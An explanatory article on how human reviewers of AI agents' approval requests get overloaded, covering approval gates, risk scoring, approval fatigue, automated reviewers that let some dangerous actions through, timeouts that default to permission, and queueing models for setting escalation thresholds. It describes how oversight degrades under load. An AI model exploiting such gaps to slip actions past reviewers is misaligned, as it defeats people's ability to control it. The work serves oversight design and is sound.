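# Human oversight capacity when many AI systems compete for a limited number of approvals

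## Approval requests, reviewers and why their time runs out

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps and acts on other systems. It may run commands, edit files, send messages or move money. Some of these actions can do irreversible damage, so many organisations require a person to approve them first. An approval request is the message an agent sends so that a person can allow or refuse a proposed action. That person is the reviewer, and the approval gate is the point in the system that holds the action until the reviewer decides.

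When one agent sends an approval request to one attentive person, the process works much like a colleague asking for a signature. It becomes difficult when one person or a small team is responsible for many agents, because agents work in parallel and without breaks, and together they can send requests faster than anyone can judge them. The problem of oversight capacity concerns what then happens to the waiting actions and to the quality of the decisions.

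### One request from start to end

An engineer at a software company might be responsible for ten coding agents. One agent, assigned to speed up customer search, proposes a command that would restructure a table in the live database.

Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the command before it reaches the database. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a design in which this software can allow an action, block it, alter it to remove the risky part, or escalate it, which means sending it to a person to decide.

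A risk score often determines which actions need a person's approval. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a working system for managing work orders in which every tool has a base risk from 0 (low) to 3 (critical). The system adds a point if the action affects more than ten items, subtracts a point if it affects only one, and adds a point if it can't be undone. It holds any action with a final score of 2 or above. If the restructuring command starts at 1, the point added because it can't be undone raises its score to 2, so it goes to the engineer.

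The information the reviewer sees varies from system to system. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, a request includes the name of the tool, the arguments the agent wants to pass to it and the agent's reason. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose also including the state of the task, the agent's confidence and any applicable constraints. The reviewer reads this, perhaps opens the code, and answers. *Sema Code* (2026), an engine for coding agents, lets her allow the action once, allow it from now on, reject it, or write a correction so that the agent reconsiders. Allowing it from now on is tempting on a busy day because she no longer has to review requests of that kind, but it also allows any she would have refused.

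When the reviewer approves an action, the agent resumes. Pan and Hou's system saves the action's parameters when it suspends the action and restores them on approval, so the agent runs the same command the reviewer read. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, adds a second check. The reviewer's approval only updates the system's records, and the gate then evaluates the action again. This check matters more the longer a request has waited, because another agent may have changed the same table in the meantime.

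Agents also send questions when they need information rather than permission. Answering these takes up time that the same engineer needs for approval requests.

### What waits, and when the person looks

A stopping request halts the agent until it gets an answer. In *Sema Code*, for example, the engine suspends the task until it receives a decision or an order to abort. A non-stopping request holds only the action awaiting approval. In Pan and Hou's system, the agent receives a notice that approval is pending, works on other tasks, and gets a message when the reviewer has decided.

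The choice looks like a matter of convenience, but it changes how overload develops. Some invented numbers help. If each of the ten agents sends four requests an hour and the engineer spends a minute on each, requests take up forty minutes of her hour. Now let the agents become twice as fast. Eighty minutes of review arrive every hour. With stopping requests the backlog, meaning the requests that have arrived and that nobody has decided yet, can never exceed ten, because a halted agent sends nothing more. The agents slow down to the engineer's pace, and each gets at most six decisions an hour where it could have used eight. If the requests are non-stopping and the agents always find other work, the backlog grows by twenty an hour and stands at 160 by the end of an eight-hour day. The agents stay busy, and the brake on new requests is gone. (How long a request waits even before the hour is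 full is a matter for queueing theory.)

A person can also review an action after it happens instead of before. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting named auto mode in which a program takes over most approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits to files inside the project go ahead without any check, because a person can review them later in the version history. This is sensible for a source file, whose old version is kept, but it would be a poor rule for the customer table or an email to a client. The reviewer also still has to read the changes, and unless something else waits on her review, work continues even if she never does it.

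Many coding tools combine plan approval with output review. Jules, Google's coding agent, presents a plan for approval before it writes code (Google, *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*) and then shows each change for inspection (Google, *Reviewing code changes*). Approving a plan reduces the number of decisions a reviewer must make, since one approval covers many steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classes it as a separate kind of approval for that reason. But the agent may depart from the plan. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and they warn that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors either.

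### Four outcomes of overload

Eighty minutes of review do not fit into an hour, so something has to give. Four things can happen, and in practice they mix.

The agents can wait for approval, but this slows the work and removes much of the reason for having agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that a user cannot start a large task and walk away when Claude Code asks before every file change and command. Waiting is usually safe, but not when leaving things as they are does harm, such as when the held action would close a security hole or stop a faulty process.

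The engineer can instead speed up. At forty-five seconds a request she clears all eighty, perhaps with no loss of scrutiny, but at ten seconds she is no longer reading them. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as the number of requests grows, and it reduces safety while saving time. It is also hard to notice, because the backlog is short, the agents are running and the log shows a human decision for every action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that a gate that escalates five hundred actions a day can be more dangerous than one that escalates five, though most people would call it safer. By the time a harmful action appears among many routine ones, the reviewer has got used to clicking "approve".

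An automated reviewer, usually a second AI model, can allow or block actions without involving a person. This saves time, but its effect on safety depends on whose judgement it replaces. In Anthropic's early tests of auto mode, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and allowed 17% of 52 dangerous ones from real sessions. Anthropic called this a substantial improvement for people who had switched all checks off, and arguably a step back for people who review every action with care. An overloaded engineer is somewhere between those groups, and finding out where requires measuring how well she reviews. Auto mode also leaves some work for people, because it hands the matter back to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

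If nobody answers, the request lapses and the outcome depends on the default. A default of refusal blocks the action, so work is lost, while a default of permission lets it go ahead without review, which reduces safety. Both defaults are in use. OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design document for a platform that runs AI agents, plans for five states of a request (pending, allowed, denied, expired and cancelled) and treats every final state except "allowed" as a refusal. It also notes that existing settings can still turn a timeout into permission. According to OpenClaw's *exec approvals*, the platform refuses by default if it cannot reach any reviewer, but the owner can configure it to allow the action. In Jules, a timer eventually approves a plan if the user navigates away from it.

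An organisation can choose among these outcomes beforehand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, once requests exceed it, adding delay, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers. These measures protect the quality of review but take time or money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses an economic model to predict that many organisations will instead deploy unverified work because of the pressure to automate. Academic publishing, where submissions have also outgrown the people who read them, offers a suggestive parallel. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two other conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented.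 Reviewers there seem to have handed over some of their judgement and skimmed some of the rest. However, they were not guarding live systems, and the figures do not prove that overload was the cause.

### Hours, attention and expertise

Reviewer capacity has at least three limits, and relieving one can leave the others unchanged.

Staff time is the easiest to count. It is the number of people on shift multiplied by the minutes each can give to requests. The forty minutes in the example refer only to staff time.

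Attention is how well a person judges within those minutes. To judge the database command, the engineer has to recall the agent's goal, what it has done and what it plans next, then do the same for a different agent moments later. Mitchell and colleagues point out that current interfaces do little to help people keep track of all this. They also cite psychological research which holds that people handle routine decisions quickly and automatically, and do not easily switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task. So even with twenty free minutes in the hour, she may quickly approve the one request that needed ten minutes of review.

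Capacity also depends on expertise. Cheng and Cheng stress that reviewers are not interchangeable, because one request needs a manager with authority over the budget and another needs a compliance officer or a specialist. If the engineer knows the search code but not the database, she can't tell whether the command is safe, even if she is well rested and has a free hour. Three other engineers may have nothing to review, but if they don't know the database either, the company still has no capacity for this request.

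Shortages of time, attention and knowledge need different remedies. Adding a second engineer doubles the staff time, but if neither engineer knows the database, they will either delay the request or approve it without understanding it. Rotating reviewers can restore attention without adding hours. Sending fewer requests saves time and attention, but it doesn't help with a decision that only one person understands.

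### Why agents multiply faster than reviewers

A company can start an eleventh agent with a command and some computing time, but it needs months to get a competent reviewer, because it has to find someone, teach them the code and its history, and let them see enough failures to recognise the next one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a widening gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The first falls as computing and accumulated knowledge grow, while the second rises because expertise is scarce and it can take a long time to find out whether a decision was right.

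Heavy use of agents may even shrink the supply of reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues discuss what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. An engineer who has stopped writing database code loses some of the knowledge she needs to judge it, and a newcomer may never acquire it. The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from other settings, such as essay writing with chatbots, and is of little use for estimating how fast reviewers lose their skill.

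Better tools could narrow the gap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests software that helps reviewers trace what an agent did, which should make each request quicker to review. Cost also limits how much review anyone will pay for. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine an agent's main selling point, which is that it works without supervision.

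### What kinds of evidence exist

Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions. In Turan's simulation, for example, a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. Turan assumed that curve and did not fit it to real people, so the simulation can show what form a problem takes but not how large it is. Experiments can test whether people behave that way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic makes the automated reviewer that it compared them with. Usage data come from real work and show how often people approve requests, but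 rarely whether they were right to. A well-documented breakdown can show how waiting, staffing and default rules interact in a live system, but it happened only once and under unusual conditions. Everyday practice is the least studied. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI consists of either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

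## How queueing theory describes a reviewer serving many agents

An engineer who spends forty minutes of every hour on approval requests has twenty minutes to spare. Her agents still wait, because three requests may arrive in one minute and none in the next five, and she can't save idle minutes for the next rush. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how long such waits are. It began with Agner Krarup Erlang's models of incoming calls at the Copenhagen telephone exchange, and much of it also applies to a reviewer handling agents' requests. Some of its assumptions fit people badly, though, and this matters most when the reviewer is close to her limit.

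### Utilisation and Little's law

The arrival rate is the number of approval requests per hour. The review time is the time the reviewer spends on one request, not counting the time it waits. Their product is the utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up. Forty requests an hour at one minute each give a utilisation of 67%.

If more than an hour of review work arrives every hour and the agents do not stop to wait, the backlog grows for as long as the load lasts. *Flow-by-Flow* states the same limit but measures review time as the time a review takes at the depth the institution requires. If eighty minutes of proper review fall due in every hour, the paper's coverage ratio (available time divided by required time) is 0.75, and either some requests go unreviewed or each gets less attention than it needs. The engineer's log might not show this shortfall. Eighty approvals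 at ten seconds each take up only 22% of an hour, so a utilisation figure based on the log would suggest spare capacity.

Under Little's law, the average number of undecided requests equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time from arrival to decision. If 24 requests arrive per hour and each is decided an average of ten minutes after it arrives, an average of four are undecided at any time. John Little published a proof in 1961. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of review, provided that in the long run as many requests leave the queue as enter it.

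This makes it useful for checking an approval system from outside. If a dashboard shows twelve pending requests on average and 24 arrive per hour, the average request stays pending for half an hour, even if the settings page lists a different response time. But requests that lapse without an answer also leave the queue, so the average time can be short even when many requests lapse.

### Waits before the hour is full

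The simplest model has one reviewer, random arrivals and exponential review times. Random arrivals (a Poisson process, in the technical term) means that a request is equally likely to come in any minute, whatever happened in the minutes before. With exponential review times, most reviews are short and a few are long, and the chance that a review ends in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already taken. Under these assumptions

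average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

where capacity is the number of reviews per hour the reviewer could complete if she were never idle. With two-minute reviews her capacity is 30 an hour. At 24 requests an hour, a request takes 10 minutes on average, of which two are the review itself. At 27 requests an hour it takes 20 minutes, and at 29 it takes 60. By Little's law, the average number of pending requests goes from 4 to 9 to 29.

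The rise is steep because the denominator is the reviewer's spare capacity, which falls from six requests an hour when 24 arrive to one when 29 arrive. If a manager saw that the reviewer was free for a fifth of her time and added a fifth more agents, arrivals would rise from 24 to 28.8 an hour, and the average time to a decision would rise from 10 minutes to 50.

These are long-run averages, and a queue near full load takes a long time to reach them. The queue settles within a few hours at 24 requests an hour, but needs on the order of a hundred hours at 29. At the higher rate, a reviewer who starts each eight-hour shift with an empty queue will therefore usually see much shorter waits than the formula gives. She loses that advantage if she leaves a backlog for the next shift.

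### Why uneven reviews cause long waits

Exponential review times are a convenience. Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine worked out the average wait for any mix of review times in the early 1930s, and the reasoning behind their formula is short. A new request has to wait for the rest of the review in progress and then for every request already in the queue. The first part averages λ × E[S²] / 2, where λ is the arrival rate and E[S²] is the average of the squared review time. For the second part, Little's law gives the number of requests in the queue as λ times the average wait, and reviewing them takes the utilisation ρ times the average wait. Adding the two parts and solving for the wait gives

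average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

The square appears because more requests arrive during a long review, and each of them waits longer for it to end.

Suppose a reviewer receives an average of 24 requests an hour. If every review takes exactly two minutes, utilisation is 80% and requests wait an average of 4.0 minutes before review. If review times are exponentially distributed with the same mean, the average wait is 8 minutes. Now suppose a better interface cuts 90% of reviews to one minute, while the remaining 10% are hard cases that take eight. The average review time falls to 1.7 minutes and utilisation to 68%, so the reviewer has more free time than with uniform two-minute reviews. But her agents wait longer, 4.6 minutes on average, because the average squared review time rises from 4 to 7.3. The hard cases take up 47% of her reviewing time.

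Irregular arrivals have a similar effect. John Kingman's approximation, also from 1961, is

average wait ≈ ρ / (1 − ρ) × (variability of arrivals + variability of reviews) / 2 × average review time

where variability is the variance divided by the square of the mean. For arrivals, the variance is that of the gaps between requests. Random arrivals have a variability of 1. With uniform two-minute reviews and 80% utilisation this gives the 4.0 minutes again, but if the variability of arrivals is 4, the wait is about 16 minutes. The approximation is most accurate near full load. Agents could easily produce such clusters, for example when one task splits into several parallel ones that all reach the same approval gate together.

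### When AI work comes back as rework

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to teams that use AI for first drafts of code, legal files or replies to customers. In the model, a task goes either to people who do all of it or to an AI system whose draft a person then checks. The checker misses some errors, which return to the same team as rework. A task on the AI route therefore requires a short check and occasionally a long repair. An approval gate works much the same way if a wrongly approved action later comes back to the engineer as an incident.

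In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task done by hand takes one hour on average, with little variation. With AI, checking takes half an hour, 15% of tasks need rework, and the average is 0.85 hours per task. AI therefore saves 15% of the team's time per task, but it lengthens the wait when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-assisted work. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual team is close to its limit, so the time saved matters more than the added variation, and the average wait is about five hours for manual work and three for AI-assisted work. They call the gap between faster tasks and slower queues the variance wedge.

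The example makes the AI route look worse than it is because it counts only the wait before someone starts on a task. When the time spent on the task is included, the AI route is slower only at rates between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks an hour, and by about a minute at most. The formula also treats the check and the repair as one continuous job, although a real repair usually rejoins the queue later. Bartolucci and Vivo used illustrative numbers that they did not fit to a workplace, and they say the variability of AI-assisted work is the hardest quantity to estimate because rare failures determine it. The mathematics is sound, but how often this mechanism makes a real team slower is an open question.

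Their condition for relieving an overloaded team depends less on these details. AI can help only if

time to check a draft + (chance that an error escapes × average rework time) < time to do the task by hand

and only if the team sends enough of its tasks through AI. With the numbers above and 1.1 tasks an hour, manual work would need 66 minutes of every hour, and the team has to route more than about 61% of its tasks through AI to bring the load below sixty. At 1.2 tasks an hour, even full use of AI needs 61 minutes, so no share is large enough. The speed at which AI produces drafts doesn't appear in the condition at all. Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that an organisation can seem to meet it by failing to count rework that falls on customers, auditors or another department.

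### Agents that stop while they wait

The formulas so far assume that requests arrive at the same rate however long the backlog is, which suits agents that keep working while they wait for an answer. If agents stop until they get an answer, ten agents can never have more than ten pending requests, and fewer are left to send new ones as more of them wait.

The machine-repair model from manufacturing fits this case. In it, a group of machines share one repairer, and each machine runs for a while, breaks down and stands idle until the repairer has fixed it. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter from a text on production systems, sets out the mathematics. Here, the agents are the machines and the reviewer is the repairer. The example assumes that an agent works for an average of 20 minutes between requests and a review takes an average of 2 minutes, with both times exponentially distributed.

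The calculation follows the number of agents at work, k. In the long run this number rises from k − 1 to k as often as it falls from k to k − 1. It rises when the reviewer finishes a request, at a rate of one every two minutes, and it falls when one of the k working agents sends a request, at a rate of k every twenty minutes. The probability of k working agents is therefore 10/k times the probability of k − 1. The reviewer is idle only when every agent is at work, so her utilisation is 1 minus the probability of that state. The results for three group sizes are:

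| Agents | Reviewer busy | Agents working (average) | Agents waiting or under review (average) | Time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 4.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 min |
| 10 | 79% | 7.9 | 2.1 | 5.5 min |
| 20 | 99.8% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.1 min |

With ten agents, the reviewer is about as busy as she was with 24 random requests an hour, but a decision takes 5.5 minutes instead of ten because agents send no new requests while they wait. Going from ten agents to twenty adds only about two agents' worth of work. The queue remains stable, but half of the twenty agents are waiting at any moment.

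The point where more agents stop being useful has a simple derivation. An agent that never had to queue would go through a cycle of 22 minutes, 20 of work and 2 of review. Eleven two-minute reviews fill 22 minutes. So a reviewer can serve at most eleven agents without delay, and only if their requests arrive at perfect intervals. In general

saturation point = (work time between requests + review time) / review time

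The chapter's two upper limits on output cross at eleven agents. One limit assumes that the reviewer is never idle, which allows at most ten agents to be working at once. The other assumes that agents never queue, which allows 20/22 of them to be working. When timing is irregular, a queue forms with fewer agents, and at eleven agents an average of 2.6 are waiting or under review. Researchers who study people supervising robots measure a related number called the fan-out, which is how many robots or agents one person can keep productively at work.

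If the reviewer takes four minutes per request to be more careful, the saturation point drops from eleven agents to six. It also drops to six if the agents become twice as fast and need approval every ten minutes. An organisation that upgrades to faster agents and keeps the same approval rules may therefore nearly halve the number one person can serve. The chapter also shows that variation in review times affects the result, but variation in the time between requests does not if the average stays the same.

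### Several reviewers and one queue

When two engineers each review 24 requests an hour from their own agents, arriving at random, a request takes ten minutes on average from arrival to decision. If they share a single queue of 48 requests an hour and whoever is free takes the next one, the average falls to 5.6 minutes with no additional staff. With separate queues, one engineer can be idle while requests pile up for the other. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, this is why operations management has traditionally favoured pooling.

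The machine-repair model shows the same gain. *Machine-repairmen problem* models a factory with 60 machines and 10 repairers. If each repairer looks after six machines alone, the factory makes 35.3 parts a day. Output rises to 37.4 when pairs of repairers share twelve machines, 39.1 with groups of five, and 39.7 with one pool of ten. It can't exceed 40, because ten repairers can keep at most forty machines running. Pairing alone brings almost half of the total gain, which helps companies that can't train everyone on everything.

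The calculation leaves out the time that pooling can add to each approval review. A colleague has to find out what an agent is trying to do, which the engineer who assigned its task already knows. The gain in the first example disappears if sharing lengthens the average review by twelve seconds, from 2 minutes to 2.2, and reading an unfamiliar agent's history could easily take longer than that.

People may also work more slowly when they share a queue than when each has their own, as servers did in the behavioural experiments of *Humans Are Not Machines*. The study links its results to how much each person's work depends on the others' and how visible the feedback is. The participants were not approving AI agents' actions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for reviewers. But a slowdown of a tenth would be enough to cancel the benefit of sharing a queue for our two engineers.

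### A burst of simultaneous requests

Average arrival rates are of little use when many agents ask at the same moment. Suppose a login service fails and forty agents each request permission to use a backup account, on top of the ordinary 24 requests an hour. The agents do not stop while they wait. The reviewer can handle 30 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only six an hour:

time to clear the burst = size of the burst / (capacity − ordinary arrival rate) = 40 / 6 = 6.7 hours

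If she answers requests in order of arrival, she answers the last of the forty after 80 minutes. She spends the other five hours or so on ordinary requests that arrived in the meantime. About 160 of these, four times the number in the burst, come in before the queue is back to normal, and the burst adds an average of 40 minutes to their usual wait.

How long the backlog lasts depends on spare capacity. With an ordinary load of 15 requests an hour, the same reviewer clears the burst in 2.7 hours. A second reviewer who joins at once clears it with her in 1.1 hours, although calling someone in and briefing them takes time. The calculation also assumes that the forty requests take the usual two minutes each. They could take less if one answer settles them all, or more if the failure makes each one hard to judge. A broadly similar backlog built up at Waymo, the robotaxi company, during a blackout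 in San Francisco.

### When speed depends on recent work

All of these models assume that the reviewer works at the same pace whether she is rested or has been deciding requests for three hours. Savla and Frazzoli drop that assumption in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009). They had in mind people who supervise unmanned aircraft, and they took their idea from the Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology, under which performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines.

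Their model gives the operator a state x between 0 and 1 that summarises how busy she has recently been. It drifts towards 1 while she works and towards 0 while she rests, at a speed set by a time constant τ. The equation is dx/dt = (b − x)/τ, where b is 1 when she is busy and 0 when she is idle. The time she needs for a task depends on x when she starts it. The proofs require only that this dependence is convex, for example U-shaped, and that performance deteriorates fast enough at high workloads.

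A follow-up paper, Savla and Frazzoli's *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators* (2011), uses a curve from one of their earlier experiments, in which a task takes 229x² − 267x + 99 seconds and x is the operator's recent workload from 0 to 1. A fully rested operator needs 99 seconds per task. She is fastest at a workload of about 58%, when a task takes 21 seconds, and slows to 61 seconds when she has been working without a break. An operator who never pauses therefore completes about 59 tasks an hour. If past work affects speed for a long time (a large τ), an operator who works about 66% of the time needs about 22 seconds per task and completes around 105 an hour.

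Holding tasks back can thus raise the number completed. Savla and Frazzoli's rule releases the next task only when x is at or below a fixed threshold, even if the operator is free and tasks are waiting. They prove that, for identical tasks arriving at regular intervals, no other rule can sustain a higher arrival rate without letting the backlog grow indefinitely. Applied to an approval gate, the rule would give the engineer short pauses when she is tempted to skip them because of the backlog.

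Uneven tasks raise the highest sustainable rate further, because recovery from a task twice as long takes less than twice the time. With τ set to five minutes and the amount of work per task spread evenly between a fifth and nine fifths of the average, the limit rises from about 107 tasks an hour to between 112 and 140. This is compatible with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which concerns how long requests wait rather than how many the operator can handle. Savla and Frazzoli did not calculate average waits, so uneven tasks may raise the limit and also lengthen the queue.

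The evidence for the model is thin. Savla and Frazzoli call the experiment behind the curve a loose justification, and Frazzoli and Savla (2012) describe later empirical support as preliminary. The near doubling of output from rest breaks depends heavily on the figure of 61 seconds at the overloaded end of the curve, and an engineer who reads database commands may have a very different curve. The qualitative claim that a person's capacity depends partly on how work reaches them is more credible than the numbers.

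### Assumptions that fail for human reviewers

Savla and Frazzoli's curve is only one way pace can depend on workload. In measurements at toll booths and in hospitals, people sped up with load in some settings and slowed down in others, so no single correction would make the standard formulas fit everyone.

How much of the queue people can see also affects how fast they work. In the experiments in *Humans Are Not Machines*, human servers slowed down when they had a poor view of how many customers were waiting, although pay for fast work could weaken or even reverse this effect. Software servers don't react this way. Showing a reviewer the number of pending requests on an approval screen may speed up their work, but some of the added speed may come from reading less.

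The models also assume that the reviewer does nothing else. The engineer with ten agents also has code to write, meetings to attend and agents' questions to answer. If these take up a third of her time, she can complete only 20 two-minute reviews an hour. A load of 24 requests an hour, which would be 80% utilisation if she only reviewed, then exceeds her capacity. Switching between agents also takes time, and the calculated capacity will be too high unless the measured review time includes it.

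The most serious gap in a standard queueing model is that it treats all completed reviews as equally good, whereas Turan and others describe reviewers whose scrutiny declines as requests accumulate. Savla and Frazzoli left accuracy for future work, and their 2011 paper cites *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) as an early attempt to include error rates.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that scrutiny can fall even if the reviewer never tires. Their reviewer weighs the expected cost of an escaped error against the delay that each minute of checking causes for everything else in the queue. She checks a draft only if its probability of containing an error exceeds

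cost of delay per unit of review time / (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

and a longer queue raises the cost of delay. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common while the number of drafts stays the same. Checking them takes more time, congestion increases, and the probability above which the reviewer bothers to check rises from about 11% to 33%. She lets through drafts that she would have examined on a quieter day. Anyone who then measured her average review time and put it into a waiting-time formula would find that she has capacity for more agents.

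## Deciding which requests should reach a person

The simplest rule for an approval gate is to escalate an action if the expected loss from allowing it exceeds the cost of a review. Expected loss is the probability of harm times the size of the harm. Suppose an agent wants to restart a billing service, and the restart has a 2% chance of causing $1,000 of damage. A review takes two minutes of an engineer's time, worth $2. The expected loss is $20, so the gate escalates the request.

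The rule gives this answer whether the engineer has no pending requests or fifty. The fixed cut-off in Pan and Hou's work-order system also doesn't depend on the number of pending requests. With fifty pending, however, a review costs more than $2 because it also makes other agents wait. The rule also doesn't account for the possibility that the 2% may go out of date as the AI or its surroundings change, that the engineer may miss the problem, or that the gate could refuse the action without a review.

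### A price for the reviewer's time

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) extends the rule to include losses from waiting. The paper focuses on fraud detection, content moderation and similar services, but an approval gate has the same parts.

In one model, tasks arrive at random and software gives each one a risk score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a higher expected loss if nobody reviews the task. How much higher depends on the AI's reliability, which changes as the AI moves at random between a stable state and one or more worse ones. In a worse state, the same score means a larger expected loss, and the difference is greatest for the highest scores.

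The system either automates each task or escalates it. For an agent, automating means allowing the action without review. Escalated tasks join a single queue served by a team of equally good experts. Each escalation incurs a fixed review fee, and each task accrues a waiting cost while it is pending.

Let V(q, θ) be the lowest expected future cost when q tasks are pending and the AI is in reliability state θ. One more escalation raises that cost from V(q, θ) to V(q + 1, θ). The difference is the shadow price of review, the cost that one more request imposes on all others by making them wait. (Wang and Rachev's figure also includes the new request's own wait.) Their rule is

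escalate if expected loss ≥ review cost + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)

The best decision now depends on future costs, which in turn depend on later decisions. The standard method for finding V starts with all future costs set to zero, works out the best decisions, recalculates the costs, and repeats until the costs barely change. This produces a table with one escalation threshold for each combination of queue length and reliability state. When a request arrives, the gate only has to look up the threshold for the current combination.

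### An empty queue and a long one

The shadow price is easy to calculate for one reviewer if requests arrive at a constant rate. For example, an engineer might be able to review 30 requests an hour and receive 24. An extra request makes her queue longer by one until she next clears it, which takes an average of (n + 1) / (30 − 24) hours if n requests are already pending. The extra request therefore adds ten minutes to the total waiting time if nothing is pending, including two minutes for its own review, and two hours if eleven requests are pending.

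Suppose a pending request costs $0.30 a minute because an agent stands idle. The shadow price is then $3 with an empty queue and $36 with eleven pending. Add the $2 for the review itself, and borrow the loss functions from Wang and Rachev's simulation: 50 × score² dollars when the AI is stable and 100 × score² when it is unreliable. The thresholds are:

| | Fixed rule | Nothing pending | Eleven pending |
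|---|---|---|---|
| AI stable | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| AI unreliable | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

An action with a score of 0.8 has an expected loss of $32 while the AI is stable. With an empty queue, review costs $5, so the gate escalates. With eleven requests pending, review costs $38, so the gate lets the action through unreviewed. If the AI then becomes unreliable, the expected loss doubles to $64 and the gate escalates again. With sixteen or more pending, no action reaches the engineer while the AI is stable, not even one with a score of 1.

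The example's price for the long queue is somewhat too high, because under Wang and Rachev's rule fewer requests would reach the engineer as the queue grew. She would then clear it sooner, and each extra request would cause less waiting. The example also uses the same price in both reliability states, although the price would probably rise when the AI is unreliable.

### How the threshold moves, and where it stops helping

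Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold never falls as the backlog grows. The proof depends on the shadow price rising with every request in the queue. Similar results for other queues go back to at least 1969. Wang and Rachev's main addition is the changing reliability.

The effect of AI unreliability on the threshold is less certain. When the AI becomes less reliable, each unreviewed action carries a larger expected loss, which is a reason to escalate more. But many more escalations are also likely to follow, making reviewers' time scarcer, which is a reason to escalate less readily. Wang and Rachev show that the threshold falls if, for every score, the expected loss rises by at least as much as the shadow price of reviewers' time. In their simulation, unreliability adds nothing to the expected loss of a task with a score of 0, so this condition could hold only if the shadow price did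 not rise. The threshold fell anyway, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

Above a certain load, no threshold for sending actions to a person is good enough. An organisation first sets a limit on the expected loss from unreviewed actions, which determines what share of actions people must review when the AI is reliable and when it is not. Suppose agents propose 100 actions an hour, 20% need review when the AI is reliable and 60% when it is unreliable, and it is unreliable a fifth of the time. That makes an average of 28 reviews an hour, which an engineer who can handle 30 can keep up with. With a tenth more agents, the average rises to 30.8, and either the backlog grows without end or so many actions skip review that the expected loss exceeds the limit.

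This is the ordinary capacity limit of a queue, applied only to the work people can't skip. It describes the long run, and long backlogs can still build up when the workload is just below the limit. If the AI is unreliable for two hours, 120 actions need review, the engineer gets through 60, and she needs another six hours to clear the rest.

Wang and Rachev simulated ten tasks arriving per minute and five reviewers who each handle 1.2 per minute. (They give the total capacity as 7.5 tasks per minute, but 5 × 1.2 is 6.) The average cost was 58.37 with a single fixed threshold, 27.00 with a threshold that responded only to the queue, and 26.05 with their full rule. About 97% of the reported reduction came from responding to the queue. Tracking the AI's reliability lowered the average cost only slightly more, but it reduced the rate of severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

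The fixed threshold was a weak baseline. Under it, reviewers had only 0.22 tasks on average, so they were busy about 4% of the time and saw fewer than 3% of all tasks. If the costs are per minute, as the other figures suggest, a standard formula for queues with several servers gives a fixed threshold of 0.3 a cost of about 23, which is lower than the cost of the supposedly optimal rule. An optimal rule can't do worse than a fixed threshold, because it could always use that threshold, so the reported savings are not reliable. The mathematics still supports a threshold that responds to the queue, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

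### When the gate can also refuse or pause

Wang and Rachev's system can only send a task to review or let it through, so it lets the task through when it lacks the capacity for a review. This may be acceptable for a card payment with a slight risk of fraud. But with an agent's request to delete a customer table, a long queue makes it more likely that the deletion will go ahead without review. Wang and Rachev do mention hiring and turning tasks away at the source as remedies for an overloaded system, but their rule never turns a task away.

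Suppose that refusing an action costs $20 in lost work. The gate then compares three costs and chooses the option with the lowest. For the action with a score of 0.8 and eleven requests pending, allowing it costs $32, reviewing it costs $38 and refusing it costs $20, so the gate refuses. Once five requests are pending, a refusal never costs more than a review, so the gate allows actions with scores up to 0.63 and refuses the rest. That limit stays at 0.63 however long the queue gets, whereas the two-option rule raised it to 0.87 with eleven requests pending.

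Refusal also changes the conclusion about overload, because a gate that refuses the requests reviewers have no time for can stay within the safety limit and keep the queue short at any load. The refused work is lost, so the organisation has to decide how much the agents can lose before they are no longer worth running. But refusal, like waiting, is unsafe when inaction causes harm.

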